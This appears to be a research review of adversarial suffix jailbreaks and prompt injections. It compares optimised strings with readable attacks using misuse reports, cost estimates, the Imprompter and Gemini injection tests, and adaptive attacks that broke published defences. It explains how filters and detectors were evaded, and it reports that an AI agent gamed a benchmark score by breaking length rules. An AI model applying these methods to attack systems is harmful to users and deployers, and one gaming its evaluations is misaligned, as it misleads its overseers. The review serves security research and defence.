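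Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a larger collection in *Do Anything Now*, finding 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped prompts with similar wording and studied the 11 largest groups. All 11 used readable strategies, such as telling the model to play a character who ignores the rules, setting the conversation in a fictional world, or claiming that the usual ethical rules don't apply.

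The collection is weak evidence about suffixes in particular, because ten of the 11 large groups had started by the time Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023. A suffix would also have been unlikely to end up in a large group, since suffixes from separate searches share little wording. Over 90% of the 131 groups had fewer than nine prompts, and the researchers did not describe the strategies used in these small groups.

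But the collection helps explain why people would have had little use for suffixes in 2023. On FlowGPT, a large prompt-sharing site, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, the closed model on which GCG suffixes worked best. Shen and colleagues tested 55 readable jailbreaks on it, and 15 got answers to more than 95% of the forbidden questions. These rates overstate how well the jailbreaks worked, because some questions asked for things like legal opinions, which models often gave without a jailbreak. Even so, anyone could find a readable prompt that nearly always worked, so they didn't need to run a search for a suffix.

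Readable jailbreaks are also easier to repair. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks worked on fewer than one question in ten. Shen and colleagues then changed 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, which raised the success rate of those jailbreaks from 47.7% to 85.7%. GCG suffixes usually fail when someone alters them, so an attacker whose suffix has stopped working will probably need to run another search.

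Public chat logs would be a more direct test, because they contain what people sent to a model rather than only what they chose to post. A researcher could search for long messages with stretches of very high perplexity, then check by hand which were attacks and which were error logs or text in mixed languages. The search would still miss some attacks, because careful attackers would avoid services such as WildChat, whose users agreed to have their conversations published.

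### What companies report

AI companies see attacks that nobody posts online. In January 2025, Google published a report on the misuse of its Gemini model. According to TechTarget, Google found no "original or persistent attempts" to use prompt attacks. Computer Weekly says Google described a "handful" of low-effort cases, including one in which a hacking group pasted published jailbreaks into Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini provided a harmless conversion script but refused a follow-up request.

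By 2026, attackers were more sophisticated, but the jailbreaks Google described were still readable. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers posed as security researchers or told Gemini to act as a senior auditor, so that searching for weaknesses in someone else's router would look like legitimate work. It also found that attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the core safeguards of frontier models.

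PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware described in the report, seems especially suited to an optimised string. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Its prompt is stored in the program, so its makers could have optimised the wording once and used it on every infected phone. Instead, they wrote a prompt that gives the model a harmless persona.

Some attackers have the technical skill to run a suffix search. Google describes scripts that get past bot checks to register premium accounts, and relay servers that pool many accounts. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. In the published cases, these attackers have used automation to get access to models and use them, not to optimise jailbreaks.

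Attackers also use readable text against defenders' AI systems. In September 2026, CTech reported Google's finding that a criminal group had put text on forbidden subjects into its malicious code so that AI security scanners would refuse to inspect it. This text is an adversarial input, but creating it did not require an optimisation search.

### What the silence can prove

Misuse reports cover only attacks that a company has noticed and chosen to include, and it may prefer not to publicise one that worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, presents case studies from eight months of activity in seven areas of harm.

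Suppose each use of a suffix has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of ending up in a public report, independently of the others. If attackers used suffixes 50 times, the chance of no report would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. If they used them 500 times, it would be about 0.7%. A lack of public reports is reasonable evidence against widespread use, but it can't rule out a few attackers using suffixes occasionally.

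The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that attackers don't use gibberish suffixes than that they don't use automated search at all. An ordinary GCG suffix stands out, so a company that screens messages should be more likely to notice it than a well-written pretext. But an analyst could easily mistake the fluent suffixes that AdvPrompter and GASP produce for handwritten jailbreaks, and might report them as such.

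Attacks on open models are harder to see. If a small business runs an open model for its customers, neither Google nor Anthropic receives the messages, and the business may not keep them or know what to look for.

Official classifications don't show how often attackers use optimised suffixes. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and security teams use its codes to label what they find. Google's May 2026 report puts persona prompts under the code "LLM Jailbreak". Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same code for a prompt assuring a model that a scam would harm nobody. The code would also fit an optimised suffix, so counting incidents by code could not show how many involved one. The NIST taxonomy describes transfer from open models as feasible, but that doesn't mean attackers are likely to use it.

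### What a suffix costs

Researchers who study attacks have seldom estimated how much money or effort an attacker would need. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning systems, published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. They argue that effort matters because a real attacker will choose the working method that takes the least money and effort.

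They illustrate this with a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Ranking teams only by queries leaves out the extra time the winners may have spent.

In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) used an open-source toolkit to run GCG, searching for a separate suffix for each harmful request with a limit of 1,000 steps. They succeeded on 41 requests, or about 80%. The average run took 123 minutes on four Nvidia L40S graphics cards, equivalent to 8.2 hours on one card. If a card rents for $1 an hour, the search costs about $8.

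This is little money for a criminal business, but it's much more than it costs to copy a jailbreak from a website. The attacker also has to set up the software, choose an open model and hope that the suffix transfers to the target model. Other searches are cheaper. Dubey and colleagues needed about 12 minutes per request on small models.

The usual reply is that a universal suffix needs only one search. One person can pay for it, and thousands can paste the result. The following formula shows how much this helps:

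cost per harmful answer = (search cost ÷ number of requests + cost of sending a request) ÷ chance of success

The cost of sending a request includes the attacker's time and the risk of losing the account. Here are some invented figures, with a search that costs $8 and a sending cost of 10 cents:

| Attack | Search cost per request | Chance of success | Cost per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New suffix for every request | $8.00 | 2% | $405.00 |
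| One suffix shared across 1,000 requests | $0.008 | 2% | $5.40 |
| The same, but the suffix transfers well | $0.008 | 60% | $0.18 |
| Copied readable jailbreak | $0 | 60% | $0.17 |

Sharing a suffix almost eliminates the cost of the search, even if a universal search costs many times more than $8. But a suffix that rarely works still takes more attempts, whether or not it is shared. The reply is correct about computation but incomplete. A shared suffix competes with a copied jailbreak only if it works about as often, and GCG suffixes worked far less often than a readable template when Luo and Han tested both on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

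Publishing a suffix also gives developers a copy, so they can block that exact string or train the model to refuse it. They can do the same with published readable jailbreaks, but users can repair those by changing a few words. Some attackers try to prevent this by keeping their prompts private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post a group of jailbreaks on public sites, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

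An attacker can also remove an open model's refusals and use that model instead of the closed one, with no company monitoring them. A suffix is worth the trouble only if the closed model can do something the open one can't.

Many attackers evidently find closed models worth using. Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw criminals and state-backed hackers using commercial models in 2026, and the account-pooling tools exist to give them more access. So open models reduce the demand for jailbreaks on commercial services but do not end it. Pooled accounts also make a ban less disruptive, which helps any attack that needs many attempts, including a suffix that seldom works.

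### Why attackers might start

The slogan about gradients covers only some ways to optimise a suffix. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which used GCG to disguise malicious files, suggests that a real attacker could use the same procedure with random changes. Boreiko and colleagues found that random search can work very well on chat models when combined with a handwritten template. Some criminals may therefore use automated search even if none of them compute gradients.

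The person running the search doesn't need to understand it either. Banerjee and colleagues used a toolkit that anyone can download, and attackers have long used tools that they could not have written. Attackers also seem to be automating jailbreaks. The security company Bitsight studied forums, code repositories and Telegram channels from July 2025 to July 2026. It found that users who had once just copied a prompt were now experimenting with disguised text, automatic retries and tests across several models. None of this requires an optimised suffix, but a program that already retries prompts on several models could easily try suffixes too.

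AI agents could do much of the remaining work for attackers. Mandiant (2026), a security company owned by Google, reports that attackers moved this year from asking chatbots for advice to having agents carry out parts of an attack. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group also described a growing shift towards groups of agents that work autonomously. Such agents could install the software, run the search and test the results on a closed model. Agents have also begun to write better search algorithms, so attackers' rare use of suffixes in 2023 and 2025 is weak evidence of what they will do in 2027.

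However, agents also make readable jailbreaks easier to develop. An agent can write a pretext, see how the target model replies and try again, without needing an open model or an attack that transfers. Easier development alone therefore gives attackers no reason to prefer suffixes. They would have a reason if developers became much better at stopping readable jailbreaks while suffixes continued to work. This could happen, because developers have the most reason to train their models against the attacks they see every day. But a suffix would also have to get past any filter for strange text, and transfer to the newest closed models much better than suffixes have in recent tests.

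## Where would unreadable text be no obstacle?

Unreadable text hinders an attacker only if a person or a filter checks it, and in a prompt injection that may not happen. The attacker can put the text in a web page's code, a long document or an email that an AI agent opens by itself, and the user may see only the agent's summary.

Where nobody would notice gibberish, a suffix's unnatural text is no obstacle, but an attacker still needs a reason to use one. Plain English would go unnoticed too, so the attacker could just write what the agent should do. An optimised string helps only if it works better than a written instruction, or if someone might glance at the text and the attacker doesn't want them to understand it.

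Injections are also harder to optimise than jailbreaks. A jailbreak search can aim for a short phrase of agreement, but an injection must usually make the agent write a complete command in the exact format its software will run. If the attacker wants to steal data, the command has to include data the attacker has never seen.

### One string for many web pages

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attack on an agent built with Browser Gym, open-source software that lets a language model operate a web browser. At each step, Browser Gym gives the model a text outline of the page, the user's goal and a list of possible actions, such as clicking a link or filling in a field, then carries out the action the model chooses. A string in the page's code therefore ends up in the middle of the model's prompt. Visitors need not see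 the string, because a page can contain text that the browser doesn't display.

The researchers used GCG to find strings that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct choose a particular action, such as clicking an advertisement or closing the tab. They started with one string for each combination of website and user goal, on five real websites. A search usually took several hours, or less than an hour if the starting string already contained the wanted action.

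An attacker can't know what a visitor will ask the agent to do, so the next strings had to work for many goals. For each website, Johnson and colleagues optimised one string on 25 goals and tested it on 200. Each string succeeded at least 83% of the time. Some failures came from instructions with only one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the home page.

The last string had to work across websites. The researchers optimised it on eight login pages to make the agent send the user's name and password to an outsider, then tried it on 11 other pages. The agent leaked both on seven of the original eight pages. On the 11 new pages, it leaked both on three and at least one on six. Three out of 11 is 27%, but with so few pages the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 61%.

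The attacker in these experiments has the model's weights, controls part of the page and knows the exact format of the agent's commands. The strings made for individual websites did not work on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. Johnson and colleagues point out that an agent would be much harder to attack if its developer kept the model secret and regularly changed the command format.

An outsider could insert the string into a page through a comment section or an advertisement. The password scenario is less convincing because it assumes that the victim has installed a malicious browser extension that inserts the string into login pages. Such an extension could probably read the password directly.

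The experiments also don't compare the optimised string with a plain-English instruction hidden in the same place. They show that an unread string can control a small agent, but not that the string has to be optimised.

### Imprompter

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) did make this comparison in *Imprompter*. They tested two commercial assistants, LeChat from the French company Mistral and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. The attack made the assistant pick out personal details from the conversation and put them in the web address of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat page tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker.

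The search was a modified GCG that minimised this loss, averaged over a set of training conversations:

loss = −log p(command | conversation + string) − λ · log p(start of command | conversation + string)

The first term covers the whole command, including the details taken from the conversation. The command's opening is the same in every conversation, and a small mistake there can stop the command from working, so the second term gives the opening extra weight. λ sets the size of this weight.

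Here the researchers wanted the text to be unreadable. People share useful prompts online, and a user might copy a malicious one, but an English version would reveal its purpose. The search started with an English instruction and replaced its words, and some runs excluded English words from the replacements. The published strings had perplexities between about 1,900 and 57,000 on a model that scores ordinary text below 10.

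The table compares optimised strings with an English instruction on 25 conversations containing personal details. The last column counts only conversations in which the assistant wrote a valid command.

| Assistant and prompt | Valid command (%) | Personal details leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised | 100 | 41.2 |
| LeChat, plain English | 44 | 48.2 |
| ChatGLM, optimised | 92 | 63.0 |
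| ChatGLM, plain English | 40 | 48.1 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough overall leak rate. On LeChat, the optimised string leaked about 41% of the details and the English instruction 21%. On ChatGLM, the figures were 58% and 19%. Another optimised string got a valid command from ChatGLM 96% of the time but leaked no personal details.

This is the best evidence that optimisation can improve an injection, but it is based on one attempt per conversation. It also compares the best of several optimised strings with a single English instruction. A person who tried several wordings might have done better.

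In a separate test, where the attack had to leak keywords from ordinary conversations, the optimised strings' advantage over the English instruction varied between models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the English instruction produced a valid command 72% of the time, compared with 79% and 82% for two optimised strings. On an open Mistral model, the rates were 86% for English and 90% for both optimised strings. However, GPT-4o judged that the leaked words revealed something important in 38% of conversations with the English instruction, compared with 84% for the better string.

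Fu and colleagues did not test whether users would trust the strings. The strings they published still contain some English words and the attacker's web address, though the researchers chose an address that doesn't look like one. Users might also be wary of pasting in text they can't read.

The researchers made the strings on open models by the same developers, assuming these were similar to the models behind the two products. They warn that transfer to a closed model may be impossible if no similar open model exists. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, for example, strings made on a small Qwen model rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* cites a 2025 method that may get around this by optimising injections against closed models through a company's fine-tuning service. Members of the Imprompter team helped develop the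 method.

Mistral learned of the attack on September 9, 2024, rated it medium severity, and fixed it four days later by no longer displaying images from outside servers. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, commented that every chat interface should do the same. The fix works without recognising strange text, and it also stops readable injections that leak data through images.

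Attackers can also use other routes, such as email. 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, an undated notice in a feed of AI security flaws, describes how commands in an email made LeChat send conversation data to an attacker. The notice's public summary doesn't mention optimised text.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind's report on defending Gemini compares readable and unreadable injections. In its tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event that contains the attacker's text. An earlier part of the conversation contains a secret, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses one of its tools to pass the secret to the attacker. The same text had to work in 500 conversations that the researchers hadn't used to create it.

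They used three automated attacks to write these texts:

- Beam Search starts with a readable request for the secret and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the wanted action more likely. It needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.
- Actor-Critic has one language model write the injection and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability of the wanted action.
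- TAP also has a language model write and revise injections, but it sees only Gemini's replies. It scores each one by how close it is to the exact command the attacker wants.

The researchers also tried GCG but dropped it after early tests because Beam Search was more efficient at finding injections that worked across different prompts. The table gives the success rate (%) of each attack's best injection at stealing passport numbers. The tests used the Flash versions of both models, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

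| Task and model | Beam Search | Actor-Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 74.8 | 66.2 | 99.8 |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 4.2 | 40.8 | 53.6 |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 59.6 | 94.6 |

On Gemini 2.0, the unreadable attack, Beam Search, could do nearly as well as TAP, but it needed more queries. For the calendar task, it sent Gemini about 125,000 queries, compared with about 4,300 for TAP. Neither was expensive, since a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

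Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on many examples of injections, which made Beam Search almost always fail, while TAP still worked most of the time. But the training examples were derived from these same attacks, so the result doesn't show how well Gemini 2.5 would resist a different search for unreadable text.

The researchers also tested a perplexity filter on the incoming emails. With Gemini 1.5, it caught between 68% and 90% of the Beam Search injections while flagging at most 1% of ordinary emails, but it did poorly against readable injections. They expected more false alarms on text that contains code, links or mathematics, and doubted that one threshold would suit every topic. False alarms on links are a serious drawback for an agent, because emails and web pages are full of them. Even at 1%, the filter would wrongly flag two emails a day for an assistant that reads 200 ordinary ones.

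A filter that catches most unreadable injections may still not stop an attacker, who needs only one to get through. If it catches 75% of injections and the attacker makes ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, assuming the results are independent. The attacker still has to find out which one passes, perhaps by testing them on their own account.

The next table shows the success rates of the best injection against each defence, for the calendar task on Gemini 2.0. The first rate in each cell is for injections made without the defence, and the second is for injections found by a search that took the defence into account.

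| Defence | Beam Search (%) | TAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 100 |
| Perplexity filter | 97.8, then 68.0 | 99.8, then 62.4 |
| Rewording the attacker's text | 17.6, then 4.8 | 77.4, then 95.2 |
| Checking the action against the user's request | 0.4, then 0.4 | 0.4, then 3.0 |

The filter barely affected the best Beam Search injection, even though the researchers had set it to flag 1% of harmless text. Both attacks were less successful when the search ran with the filter in place. The researchers think this may be because the defended model gives the search a poor signal. An attacker would do better to make injections without the filter and then see which ones pass it.

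As with jailbreaks, rewording worked much better against the unreadable attack than against the readable one. The defender therefore doesn't have to recognise an unreadable string to stop it, but rewording requires an extra run of a language model for every incoming text.

The last defence uses a separate model to check whether the action Gemini proposes fits the user's request. Sending an email, for example, doesn't fit a request for a summary. The model is given only the request and the proposed action, not the attacker's text. The check is weaker when the attacker's action resembles the requested one, such as when the user wants some emails forwarded and the attacker changes the recipient.

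So an attack can be noticed even if nobody looks at the injected text. The user may also notice it in the agent's final reply, though *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a conference paper on injected agents, finds that only some successful attacks show up there.

### Unreadable text and optimised text

Unreadable text doesn't have to come from a search. In August 2026, Townsend reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had used encrypted instructions to get past both assistants' safeguards. Ars Technica called the Grok attack a "deceptively simple trick" (*Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, 2026). TAP's injections, by contrast, are optimised but readable.

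| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by a person | Ordinary injections | Encrypted instructions |
| Found by automated search | TAP, Actor-Critic | GCG strings, Imprompter |

The encrypted instructions are good evidence that strange text can get through to a commercial assistant. But we can learn little about suffixes from them, because a person designed the method without needing gradients.

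Readable injections often work in the same unread places. In June 2025, Willison described how the security company Aim Labs attacked a Microsoft assistant with an email that told it in plain English to find the most sensitive information available. *ContextLeak* (2026) hides its attack in the names and descriptions of an agent's tools, which users have little reason to read, yet a language model writes them in ordinary prose. Real attackers also seem to use readable text in their own sessions with AI, where they have no victim to hide it from. According to *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, an article by the consultancy Convective, Cisco's security researchers examined prompt logs from attackers' computers and found that the attackers mostly just claimed to have permission.

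A handwritten injection that fails can also be improved with little optimisation. Google's researchers took a short English instruction that worked in 4% of their validation conversations with Gemini 2.0 and randomly changed its capital letters and vowels. After 100 rounds, it worked in 32%. The result looked odd but was still readable.

The argument that suffixes are a realistic threat when nobody reads the input is strongest for an agent that is built on a known open model, or a close relative of one, and often ignores plain instructions. LeChat and ChatGLM fitted this description in 2024, and optimised strings worked clearly better on them than the English instruction did. The argument is much weaker for closed models whose developers train them against injections. On Gemini 2.5, the unreadable attack failed almost completely, while the best readable one still succeeded on more than half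 of the email tests. This is the opposite of the possibility raised in the previous section, that such training would stop readable attacks first and leave attackers with a reason to try suffixes.

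## What do suffix attacks show about a model or a defence?

Researchers and developers use suffix searches to test models and defences, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether criminals use them too. But finding a suffix that works shows little about how the model treats ordinary users, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Worst case and typical case

In a worst-case test, any input that gets a harmful answer counts as a failure, however strange it looks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judge defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, because they want to learn whether the defence can be broken at all. By their standard, a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics cards can break it in a day.

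A typical-case test measures how often a model fails on the inputs that people normally send. Let harm(x) be 1 if the input x gets a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the share of normal traffic that consists of x. Then:

worst case = the largest value of harm(x) for any input x

typical case = Σ p(x) · harm(x)

A model's worst-case and typical behaviour can differ enormously. There are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Suppose that one in every 10^60 of them makes the model comply with a certain harmful request. There are then 10^30 working suffixes that a search could find, so in the worst case the model complies. But someone who typed random tokens after the request would almost never hit on one, and honest users don't type such tokens at all, so the model's typical behaviour hardly changes.

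A working suffix proves that the model can still produce the harmful answer, provided the judge scored the reply correctly. This refutes a claim that safety training has removed the ability, but it doesn't show how the model responds without the suffix.

A typical-case test estimates how often a model fails. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen user requests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such requests. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker's requests, which aren't chosen at random. A failed suffix search doesn't give a similar bound, because it follows one path through the possible suffixes instead of sampling them at random.

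Average success rates can hide the worst case even when the test includes attackers. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, has 21 scenarios in which language models attack an agent. Overall, the attacks succeeded at similar rates on Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4.

### Training against suffixes

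Training a model on adversarial suffixes can help it do well on a suffix test. *HarmBench* (2024) describes R2D2, a version of the open model Zephyr 7B trained to refuse harmful requests with adversarial suffixes attached. GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time on R2D2, compared with 69.4% on the ordinary Zephyr 7B. R2D2 still did well on a test of everyday conversation.

Two months later, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reported that a prompt with a different structure succeeded on 90% of requests to R2D2 without any optimisation, and on 100% with a random search added. The paper's explanation is that R2D2 had learned to refuse one kind of prompt, a request followed by a suffix. The GCG score did not reveal this weakness, but it was already visible in HarmBench's own results, where the readable attack TAP had succeeded 61% of the time.

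Making GCG suffixes during training is also slow, since a single one can take 256,000 tests. Many researchers therefore perturb a harmful prompt's embeddings instead. At each training step, they take a few gradient steps to make a harmful answer more likely, then train the model to refuse the perturbed prompt.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including MixAT, which adds some attacks made of real tokens. It also cites evidence that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones. The length of attack that a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the length of the training suffixes would protect against attacks four times as long.

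Training on perturbed embeddings can help a model resist typed attacks, even though these embeddings usually match no real token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a much simpler system, a linear transformer that learns to solve regression problems. The paper proves an upper limit on this system's error under a suffix attack, and the limit falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. This result may partly explain the benefit in language models, but the simpler system doesn't process language, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

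Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained in these ways remain vulnerable when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They think the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. Their method uses a second language model to generate more varied prompts, then perturbs their embeddings.

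Past-tense requests also show that suffix tests can give a misleading ranking of models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), rewriting each request in the past tense up to 20 times succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4o and 74% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Luo and Han's tests of GCG suffixes, GPT-3.5 was instead far more vulnerable than GPT-4o. The two papers used different requests and judges, so only the order of the models is worth comparing. A tester who had tried only suffixes would have thought GPT-4o much safer than it was, which supports the advice of Microsoft's red team to try simple attacks first.

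### When a search finds nothing

A search can fail because the model is strong or because the search is weak. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that searches can be weak by testing the best ones of the time on puzzles with known solutions. The searches failed to find most of those solutions.

Sometimes the attacker needs more tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded when only the first message counted, and between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could adapt over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. For suffixes, *SALSA* (2026) argues that searching separately for each request can miss weaknesses, so it learns what successful suffixes have in common and generates new ones that work on many requests.

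The search may also have the wrong goal, as happened with JBShield, a defence that flags a prompt only if the model's activations show strong signals of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its designers reported that GCG never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, even with a loss adapted to the defence. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the designers didn't describe that loss in detail or publish the code. Ordinary GCG also failed in Derya and Sunar's experiments.

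They then tried three other losses on 100 harmful requests. The published success rates leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix, so the last column gives the number of successes out of all 100:

| Signal that the search tried to weaken | Suffixes produced | Published success rate (%) | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal signal | 98 | 6.1 | 6 |
| JBShield's harm signal | 94 | 50.0 | 47 |
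| Both | 88 | 53.4 | 47 |

Weakening refusal alone rarely worked, because JBShield detected almost all of those suffixes. Weakening the harm signal was enough to avoid detection, because JBShield flags a prompt only when it finds both signals. Derya and Sunar present the combined loss as the strongest attack, but it jailbroke no more requests than weakening the harm signal alone. The 47 successes show that the reported 0% came from the choice of attack. JBShield also has a second part that adjusts the model's activations when it detects a signal. With that part switched on, the combined attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

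Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that compares the refusal signal across several layers and tokens. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than JBShield originally faced, because the attackers knew exactly how the defence worked. But Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence, and JBShield also looked strong when only its designers had attacked it.

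Some defences work by making the search fail. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, train a model so that certain rare tokens appear to bring a suffix search closer to success but leave it stuck. If a suffix with these tokens works anyway, the tokens identify it as an attack.

They say that this reduces the average success rate to below 0.01%, but their results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. They also count a harmful answer as a successful defence if the suffix contained a marked token. The model gave 124 harmful answers in about 1,500 attempts, or 8%, and 109 of those followed a suffix that contained a marked token. The undefended models failed 53% of the time, so the improvement is large, but much smaller than they claim.

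When Du and colleagues gave the attacker a list of the marked tokens to avoid, GCG still never succeeded. They attribute this to a loss that has become too uneven for the search to follow. If so, the model may have as many working suffixes as before, but they are harder to find with this search. The test also covered 25 requests to a model on which GCG had succeeded only 28% of the time without the defence.

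### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The researchers used three kinds of automated attack. In the first, a language model proposed attacks and learned from the results through reinforcement learning. In the second, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks from earlier rounds. The third was GCG. The first two mostly produced readable text.

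Eight of the 12 defences were meant to protect AI agents from prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows seven of them with two underlying models. "Fixed" is the success rate (%) of a standard injection from the benchmark, and "search" is the success rate of the rewriting attack with up to 800 tries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
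|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

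The fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a tester who used only that injection would have judged the model safe with or without a defence. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The eighth was Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Its designers had inserted instructions into documents using a fixed template and trained the model to prefer answers that ignored them. They had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think such training fails because the attacks used in it are too weak, and that it would give real protection only if the attacks were optimised during training.

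The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains models to disrupt their own activations when those begin to represent harmful content. Its designers include three of the researchers who developed GCG. Derya and Sunar cite another study whose attack also succeeded 100% of the time, after making three changes to the embedding attack that the designers had used in their own tests.

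These results are limited evidence about suffixes in particular. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other methods. But they ran GCG on only one defence, RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, almost as often as the reinforcement-learning attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. So their judgement is based more on experience with earlier gradient attacks than on this comparison.

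They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write prompt injections. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29, and one of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the search.

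So the competition shows that the search missed attacks that people could find, but not that a typical expert beats a program. Simple gradient methods were far better than any person at finding weaknesses in image classifiers. Testers can't assume the same for language models, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers also try to break their defences by hand.

### Suffix searches written by AI agents

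*Claudini* (2026) found that the gradient searches had a lot of room for improvement. The researchers gave AI agents the code for more than 30 published suffix attacks and a program that scored new ones using a fixed amount of computing. An agent would write a new search algorithm, test it, read the score and try again, about 100 times. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the suffix made the model label a harmful request as safe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best earlier method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. An attacker would still have to get the harmful answer from the chatbot the classifier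 protects.

The second target was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The suffix had to make the model write one particular word instead of doing the user's task. The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Writing one word is easier than calling a tool with the right details, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that suffixes are a stronger attack than the readable injections that reached 96% on AgentDojo.

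Both tests were white-box. The agents had developed the second set of algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, but the algorithms still needed Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to find suffixes for it. The results therefore show that a better search can find more weaknesses in a model whose weights are available, but not that the suffixes work on closed models.

The agents practised finding 15 tokens that made a model write ten randomly chosen ones. This is a useful test of search methods because a solution should exist, as an instruction to repeat the ten tokens would fit within 15. As with the puzzles of Carlini and colleagues, a failure therefore probably means that the search missed a solution. On targets that the agents hadn't seen, the strongest earlier method ended with an average loss of 4.02, or 2.45 after automatic tuning. Claude's best algorithm ended at 0.26.

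The agents achieved this with few new ideas, mainly by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. They did much worse when they started with only GCG. Some also gamed the score. In one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and chose random seeds that happened to score well. This improved its score on the practice request but didn't help on others.

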